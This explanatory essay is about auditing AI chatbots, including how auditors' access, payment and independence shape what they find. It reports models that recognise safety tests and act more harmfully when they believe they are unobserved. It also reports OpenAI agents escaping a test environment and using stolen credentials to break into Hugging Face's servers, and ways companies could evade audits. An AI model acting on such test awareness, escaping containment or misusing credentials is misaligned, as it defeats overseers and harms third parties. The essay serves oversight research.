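An auditor can test the same system the public uses and still see something unlike what most people see. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) found that Twitter's recommendations during the 2022 midterm elections depended heavily on whom a user followed. It also found a small skew to the right, as earlier research had for accounts that followed nobody. An auditor who used only such accounts would have measured the small skew and missed the larger differences between users.

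Outsiders can measure what is available to each group of users more easily than what each person receives. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) mapped the public pages and groups that different kinds of people follow, but could not observe the personalised mix of content that Facebook served them.

A chatbot's answers can depend on its memory of earlier conversations, the user's own instructions, and whether the user pays. Companies that sell access to a model also choose how randomly it picks words, how strongly to discourage repetition, and which default instructions to add. They usually don't document these choices, according to *API-TAIL* (2026). A company may also run several versions at once, as OpenAI did when it tried its flattering update on a small share of users. An auditor therefore needs a list of every version and setting in use, with the share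 of conversations that use each, before deciding what to test.

### Companies that treat testers differently

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the classic case of a product that met emissions limits only during tests. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* explains that software in cars from model years 2009 to 2015 detected official emissions tests from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. The software turned on the full emissions controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

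The laboratory readings were accurate, so more precise laboratory measurements would not have helped. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. After Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 what it had done, the US Environmental Protection Agency told manufacturers that it would add tests designed to find such software (The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015)).

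An AI company could recognise an auditor from an account name, a payment card, or questions copied from a published test, and send those requests to a better-behaved version. Something close to this happened on social media, where Japanese regulators used Meta's public ad library to look for scams. Meta's staff identified the popular search terms, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the apparent scams they found, according to internal documents described in Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters investigation. The stated aim was to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". On the last four days of one such effort, the searches found no apparent scams.

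Meta said it was disingenuous to call the deletions misleading, because an ad deleted from the library also disappears from Facebook and Instagram. The deletions did protect some people, but they also made the regulators' search results look cleaner than the platforms were. A Japanese legislator publicly praised the improvement.

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies whether an auditor can choose questions that make evasion impossible. It considers software that answers yes or no, such as a system that accepts or rejects applicants. The auditor measures the gap in acceptance rates between two groups. The company may then replace its model, but the new one must repeat every answer the auditor recorded, because the auditor could ask the same questions again.

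Suppose two groups each have 5,000 possible applicants, and the auditor tests 250 from each and finds no gap. If the company's model can fit any pattern of answers, the replacement can repeat those 500 answers, then accept everyone else in one group and reject everyone else in the other, which creates a gap of 95 percentage points. Testing a different 500 applicants would not have prevented this, because their answers place no limit on the answers for anyone else. Godinot and colleagues proved that, for models this flexible, no way of choosing questions protects the auditor better than random sampling. Choosing questions carefully can help with simpler models, because each answer restricts what the others can be.

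Real models have some limits, but in experiments with common ones, the more flexible models were harder to audit robustly. Large language models are very flexible. Auditors can still use a random sample to measure the model that answered, but they cannot guarantee from it how a replacement will behave. Godinot and colleagues therefore want regulators to have more access than just being able to ask the model questions.

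They also assumed that the company answers truthfully during the audit. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*. With 400 test cases split evenly between two groups, a company can hide a one-percentage-point gap between them by changing just two answers.

An auditor can look for such changes by putting some of the same questions to the public service from hidden accounts. If a special version for auditors answered 10% of questions differently, comparing 30 answers would reveal at least one difference 96% of the time. If the company had altered only two answers in 400, 30 comparisons would reveal a difference 14% of the time. The remedy in the 2026 paper is to make the company answer a much larger set of questions, then use encryption so the auditor can retrieve the answers it wants without revealing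 which ones. The company must then alter many more answers to be confident of passing. The method suits yes-or-no decisions best, because a chatbot can give two different answers to the same question even when nobody is cheating.

### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to recognise a test, but a language model may learn to do so without its developers intending it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that it could undermine the evidence from safety tests, because a deceptive model that recognised a test could appear harmless and then act differently in use. O'Brien concludes in *Evaluation Awareness* that leading models can already distinguish many tests from real use, and that some models reason about how to respond.

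The best evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour comes from experiments on models' internal workings. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Hobbhahn (2025) reported that a model did more covert harm when researchers weakened its recognition that it was in a test, and less when they strengthened it.

This research mostly concerns deception and dangerous abilities, so it is uncertain how much test recognition distorts measurements of flattery or political slant. Some distortion is plausible, because a thousand requests that differ only in a party's name look very much like a test. Auditors with access to a model's internals could adjust them to reduce test recognition, then repeat their tests. They could also use conversations in which real people asked for help.

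### Sampling real conversations

An auditor who samples past conversations avoids both problems, because neither the company nor the model knew at the time which ones the auditor would pick. The company would store each conversation with its date, model version and system prompt. Every day it would give the auditor a digital fingerprint of the log, a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits the log. The auditor would then choose conversations at random, without notice. Reviewers could read them, with names and addresses removed, on a locked-down computer and take away only the grades they gave.

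This shows what users received under their actual settings, provided the log is complete. The auditor can check that by holding conversations from hidden accounts and looking for them in the log. If the company had left out 5% of conversations at random, an auditor who planted 60 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. A company that left out only conversations in which the system flattered the user would be harder to catch, so the auditor should plant some of those too.

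The main drawback of auditing with past conversations is the risk to users' privacy. Removing a name does not make a chat anonymous if the user describes a rare illness and a small town. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) adds that evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. Past conversations partly meet that need, because the auditor doesn't have to show the company any questions.

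Random sampling also often misses brief faults. Grok's 16 hours in July were 0.18% of a year, and a random sample of 299 conversations from the whole year would have a 58% chance of missing those hours entirely. The auditor also needs the company's record of changes and incidents, so it can take extra samples around each one.

### An audit on 1 March and an update on 10 March

Suppose an auditor tests a chatbot on 1 March 2027 and concludes that it flatters users in under 1% of relevant chats. On 10 March the company releases an update. The auditor's opinion still covers the version tested, and it can reasonably be extended to chats up to 9 March if records show that the model, prompt and other settings stayed the same. It gives no assurance about the new version.

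A conclusion about the company's controls might stay valid a little longer. If the auditor also found that the company tests every release for flattery and blocks those that fail, readers have some reason to expect that the update passed. But on 10 March only the company knows whether it tested the update.

Accountants have dealt with this problem in reports on service organisations, such as companies that run payrolls or store data for others. A type 1 report covers whether controls were suitably designed and in place on one date. A type 2 report also covers whether they worked throughout a period, often six to 12 months, so the auditor has to test examples from across the period. If a customer needs assurance for the months after that, the service company may supply a "bridge letter", which the auditor does not check, stating that nothing important has changed.

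An audit opinion that covers a whole period can also hide a recent change. Suppose the auditor reports on the chatbot from 1 January to 31 March. The old version was in use for the first 68 days and flattered users in 0.5% of relevant chats. The new version was in use for the last 22 days and did so in 2%. If people used the chatbot equally every day, the rate for the quarter is 0.87%. The claim of "under 1%" is true for the quarter, even though everyone is now using a version that doesn't meet it. The report should give a separate result for each major version and state which one was in use on the last day.

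Someone also has to decide which updates need a new test. The British government's AI Security Institute suggests testing again after significant changes, such as a model update, a new tool like web search, or the ability to handle longer conversations. But a few lines of old instructions were enough to make Grok praise Hitler, and a change that small might not seem significant. A safer rule would be to run a short, secret set of questions after every change and reopen the audit if the results shift by more than an agreed amount. Software could do most of this in minutes, but it would miss any fault the questions didn't cover.

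### Matching an answer to the audited model

If an auditor has a copy of the model it examined, it can check whether the company is still using that model. It sends ordinary questions to the company's public system and calculates how likely its own copy would have been to choose each word of the answers. Too many unlikely words suggest that a different model wrote the answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) explains that the questions should look ordinary because a dishonest company could spot unusual ones and send only those to the genuine model.

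Such tests cost little to run, but a company can weaken them by substituting another model only some of the time. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that one earlier test did no better than chance when a substitute produced 20% of the answers. Newer tests detect partial substitution better. Legitimate differences in settings can still cause false alarms, a problem *API-TAIL* was designed to reduce. These methods also need the model's weights, which are public for some models but not for ChatGPT or Claude. For those, the auditor would have to run the test inside the company against a sealed copy. A mismatch would show that something had changed, but not whether the chatbot had become more flattering.

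Cryptography can provide stronger evidence. The company gives the auditor a digital fingerprint of the model's weights. It later produces a "zero-knowledge proof", a calculation showing that the model with that fingerprint produced a particular answer, without revealing the weights. Godinot and colleagues note in a 2026 paper that such methods usually need the company's active cooperation and can require a great deal of computing. In 2024, researchers needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a 13-billion-parameter model, a small model even then. An auditor could reduce the computing needed by demanding proofs for only a random sample of the answers the company had already given.

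Secure hardware is much faster. A protected part of the server's chip signs a statement identifying the software the server is running, and a user's app can refuse to connect if that isn't the software it expects. Apple has used a system like this since 2024 to protect the privacy of requests iPhones send to its AI servers. Users don't have to trust the chatbot company's description of its software, but they do have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the physical security of the data centre.

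For most claims about influence, a record of changes, hidden accounts and random samples of real conversations would probably reveal more for the money than cryptographic proofs and secure hardware. Those are worth their cost mainly where a company has a strong motive to cheat, and they have to cover the system prompt, filters and memory as well as the weights. Otherwise a company could run the audited model with the instructions Grok had in July 2025, and every answer would still match the audited fingerprint.

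## Can an auditor be independent of a company that pays it and controls its access?

Random samples of real conversations can show an auditor that a chatbot flatters people, but the public finds out only if the auditor is willing to report it. An auditor has reasons to be lenient if the company chose it, pays it and could deny it access next year.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where factories likely to pollute heavily needed a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator to change this arrangement for some factories. They published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

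The experiment covered 473 factories over two years, starting in 2009. The researchers picked 233 at random for a new arrangement and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new arrangement, factories got an auditor at random, and a central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee. Engineers also repeated the auditor's measurements at randomly chosen factories, usually within days. These repeat measurements were called back-checks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the back-checks.

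Auditors under the old arrangement reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, so they seem more likely to have been made up than to have come from faulty equipment. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report that a factory met the limit when it did not.

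Factories under the new arrangement also reduced their pollution, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had good reason to cut back because the regulator could close a factory with very high readings.

Many auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more truthfully on the factories that had not hired them. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. But the experiment changed assignment, payment and checking together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

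Judging whether a chatbot flatters its users is harder than measuring a factory's soot, but a chatbot audit would be easier to double-check in one way, because a second reviewer can read exactly the same stored conversations as the first. A factory's smoke changes from day to day, so if a second reading differs from the first, the auditor can blame a change in conditions.

The history of bond ratings also suggests that it matters who pays. Standard & Poor's charged investors for its ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issue the bonds. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie found in 2012 that its ratings had been lower than those of Moody's, which already charged issuers, and that they rose to about the same level after the change.

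### Bias without dishonesty

Most auditors would never fabricate results, but a conflict of interest can still affect their judgement. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued that people who would benefit from a particular answer tend to interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour without noticing.

In one experiment, participants read the same information about a company for sale while playing the buyer, the seller, or an auditor for one of them. The seller's auditors valued the company more highly than the buyer's auditors did, even in private estimates that the researchers rewarded for accuracy. In another experiment, professional auditors judged ambiguous accounting cases. On average, they were 30% more likely to accept a company's accounts if they imagined that the company, rather than someone else, had hired them.

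Penalties deter deliberate lies, but they do little about a bias that the auditor is unaware of. Such a bias can easily affect judgments about flattery. Suppose an auditor reads 1,000 conversations and finds six clear cases of flattery and ten borderline ones. Counting three of the borderline cases gives a rate of 0.9%, and counting five gives 1.1%. Two honest auditors could therefore disagree about whether the chatbot exceeds a 1% limit.

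The experiments may exaggerate the problem, because the participants risked no lawsuit and no colleague reviewed their work. Studies of real audits have had mixed results. In 2002, Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam studied audit firms' warnings that financially distressed clients might fail. They found no sign that firms earning large consulting fees from a client were less willing to give one.

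### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron for 16 years. In 2000, Andersen earned $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Some of its staff had permanent offices in Enron's headquarters, and Enron had hired many former Andersen employees. Early in 2001, Andersen removed an internal expert, Carl Bass, from Enron matters after he objected to Enron's accounting and Enron complained about him.

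Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen had shredded documents about its Enron audits, and in 2002 a jury convicted it of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It made independent board members responsible for hiring and paying the auditor, and limited the partner in charge of an audit to five years in a row. The company still chooses and pays its auditor.

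The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the same law created, still finds many weak audits. In 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion, down from 46% in 2023. At the four largest American firms, the rate was 20%. The board chooses some audits because they are riskier, so the average audit is probably better. A weak audit also does not mean the accounts were wrong. Some of the weak audits probably resulted from overwork or inexperience rather than a wish to please the client.

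### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Andersen, Enron's auditor, had offices inside the company, which makes it an awkward precedent for the embedded evaluators who began moving into AI companies in autumn 2026. In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outsiders "employee-like access" and compared them with the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Sam Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

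Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that a team from METR had started work. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have Anthropic computers and office space, and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

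Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

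| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Similar to internal risk staff, with a few exclusions | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models subvert their developers' controls | Agreed claims, models and periods | OpenAI can request redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
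| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run, and monitoring | Model versions and records from that run | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' inner workings during training | "Deep access", not further defined | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings |

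METR has the most freedom at Anthropic, where it can publicly question a redaction without revealing what the company removed. Its project at OpenAI is narrower than METR had proposed, which OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that Mother Jones quotes. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and the choice of evaluators but concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise.

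These terms still give evaluators more freedom than OpenAI had allowed a few months earlier. For a trial that began in July, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, and OpenAI accompanied both on site. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what it had removed. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not verified this.

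### Money and other ties

METR's finances do not look much like Arthur Andersen's. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. Donations pay for most of its work, and it cannot take them from employees of the leading AI companies. But it accepts what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning large amounts of free use of the companies' models.

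Some of the other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Anthropic is working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture has had a partnership with Anthropic since December 2025, under which it planned to train about 30,000 employees to use Claude. Accountants' ethics rules treat a close business relationship like this as a threat to independence. Anthropic wants evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally.

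Goodfire is the clearest case at OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down that much money is a sign of independence, but an evaluator that might receive another offer has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked more like contract work for OpenAI, which seems right because the project's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

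METR has provided the best evidence that an evaluator can be dependent on companies without being paid by them. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the report, but any of them could have withdrawn beforehand without the public knowing. METR explained that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and that this had affected its decisions. It allowed silent withdrawals, seldom challenged redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither fully defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions. It also tried not to encourage comparisons between companies.

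METR stands by its conclusions, and few accounting firms would describe so frankly how they treat their clients. But METR's description shows that access can put the same pressure on an evaluator as a fee does, because an evaluator that loses access to the leading companies can't do the work its donors pay for.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that such an auditor cannot be independent. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shared a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accounting firm with such ties would probably have to decline the audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic could end its access at any time. The comparison with accountants is fair, but the conclusion goes too far, because METR and Redwood found and reported weaknesses at OpenAI, including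 one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. Gyges is right, though, that a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors.

### Talking to staff

The agreements also differ in how freely evaluators can talk to employees. Apollo can speak only to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, although it can suggest names (UA.News). Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

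OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. It also pointed out that evaluators can ask to speak to more people.

Enron shows why unplanned conversations are useful. In August 2001, Sherron Watkins, one of its vice presidents, called a former colleague at Arthur Andersen to share her fears about the accounts. Andersen received the warning, although it did too little about it. Apollo's terms would have required it to bring in the company before discussing such a warning in any detail.

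An auditor of influence would need similar conversations. An evaluator who had no access to Slack and could speak only to approved contacts might never have heard that staff were uneasy about OpenAI's flattering update.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate. In the published report, METR (2026) said that OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the scope and terms of the work. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigators.

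In early October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

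Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety committees said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang thought the dismissals would discourage colleagues from working closely with outsiders.

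OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the breach went beyond what their letter described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, in a statement carried by Financial Express in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the alleged misconduct included sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

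OpenAI did not say publicly what the three had mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Korbak had feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. Instead, OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR about six weeks later, though Korbak saw the programme's narrow terms as a retreat from Altman's promise.

Even if the dismissals were justified, they could make employees more cautious with evaluators, because staff do not know what the three did wrong. A written rule on what employees may tell evaluators would help, and the law could too. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to managers with the power to act, but it does not list outside evaluators among the people they can safely tell.

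### Influence is outside the announced scopes

None of the four projects at OpenAI would measure how ChatGPT influences its users. OpenAI's announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz, says the first assessments concern alignment and safeguards "during training and internal use". While investigating whether training rewards subversion, Apollo could find records that also show whether training rewards flattery, but flattery is not one of its agreed claims.

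SecureBio's work for Anthropic covers weapons, and METR's focuses on risks, incidents and safety practices. Faculty's planned work is broader and includes checking whether models behave as intended, according to NDTV. Anthropic does not intend Claude to flatter people or favour a political party, so Faculty could check for both, although neither company has announced such checks.

The ban on customer data is a bigger obstacle than the choice of subjects. METR has deeper access than any other evaluator at either company, but if the ban covers users' chats, METR could not randomly sample real conversations at Anthropic. It could show that training rewarded flattery, but not how often the model flatters users. The ban protects people's privacy, so an audit of influence would need a separate arrangement for reading chats.

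### When the auditor is also an AI

Questions about an auditor's independence usually concern people and money, but AI models now do some of the evaluators' work. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They admitted that the agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones.

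An AI auditor might also share the faults of the system it audits. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading independence from 0 to 3 on three scales. The first grades who controls the auditor, from a company reviewing itself up to an auditor appointed and paid by someone else, with an enforceable right of access. The second grades how many components, such as the underlying model, the auditor's AI shares with the audited system. The third grades the evidence by who could have altered it undetected.

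The proposal concerns AI agents, but its mathematics also applies to a chatbot audit. Suppose a company's own filter misses a fraction *p* of flattering answers and the auditor's AI grader misses a fraction *q*. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss the same answer is

*pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

If a company and its auditor each miss 20% of flattering answers and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same answer only 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 12%. With a perfect correlation, they miss the same 20%, and the auditor catches nothing the company missed. Hiring more graders of the same kind does not help much. If the correlation between any two graders is ρ, *n* graders are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten graders are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding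 more can never raise that above two.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate, as an illustration, that an internal audit team using an AI agent from the same model family as the agent it audits would report only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. The figure assumes, among other things, that 90% of the AI auditor's misses have a cause it shares with the audited agent. Nobody has measured this share for flattery. A model trained on users' approval might well mistake flattery for warmth when grading another model trained the same way, so an auditor should use graders from several developers and have people check a sample. Anthropic did part of this when it had GPT-5 repeat Claude's grading of political answers.

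An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. An embedded evaluator who relies on logs that the company controls would therefore get at most 1, even with complete access and no financial ties. That is a useful warning, but METR would then get the same overall grade as a consulting firm hoping for more work from the company, so readers would learn more from seeing all three grades.

### Remedies

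A separate fund could pay auditors with money collected from the companies, as the central pool did in Gujarat. Auditors would no longer fear losing a fee, but the companies would still control access, and they would regain much of their influence if they ran the fund. Donations keep company money out, but donors then decide which risks get attention. METR's mission, for example, is to help avoid catastrophes.

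Random assignment would stop a company from choosing its own auditor. Suppose an auditor charges $1 million a year and expects to keep a satisfied client for ten years. A negative report after the first year could cost it the remaining $9 million. If a regulator assigns auditors at random each year, a negative report costs it nothing. The main difficulty is that there are few qualified auditors, and they have different specialities. SecureBio could not simply swap audits with a team of psychologists. AI companies also worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, and random assignment would probably expose each company to more evaluators. A regulator could draw from a short list of vetted auditors for each subject, and let a company reject one only for a specific conflict of interest.

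Rotation limits how friendly an auditor and a company can become. The EU generally makes listed companies change audit firms after ten years, though member states can allow longer. In the United States, the House of Representatives voted in 2013 to stop the oversight board from requiring such changes, and the board dropped the idea. But new auditors know less about the company, and Van Johnson, Inder Khurana and Kenneth Reynolds found in 2002 that accounts were less reliable in an audit firm's first two or three years with a client than in the next few. Rotation should follow a fixed schedule, because a company that can change auditors whenever it likes, as X did, can avoid one that has criticised it. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore recommended fixed terms during which the company cannot dismiss the auditor.

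Back-checks have received less attention in AI than how auditors are paid, although Brundage and colleagues suggest repeat audits. Suppose a regulator repeats one audit in five, chosen at random. If an auditor wrongly passes three chatbots, there is a 49% chance that the regulator will repeat at least one of those audits. If it wrongly passes ten, the chance is 89%. Back-checks would also help against unconscious bias, because the second team could grade the same conversations without knowing the first team's verdict.

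Guaranteed publication is probably the easiest remedy, and companies could adopt it immediately. Suppose ten companies agree to an audit, four fail, and two of those four withdraw before publication. Readers see eight reports with two failures, or 25%, when the true rate is 40%. If the auditor announced every engagement at the start, readers would at least know that two reports were missing. A regulator could read the full reports and settle disputes over redactions. California's auditor registry will exclude auditors with certain financial ties, but it will not choose auditors for companies or publish audit reports.

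Each remedy leaves a different kind of dependence, so they work best together. METR takes no fee from Anthropic but has access only because Anthropic agreed to it. The DSA requires OpenAI to hire an auditor for ChatGPT. That auditor will have a legal right of access, but OpenAI will choose and pay it.
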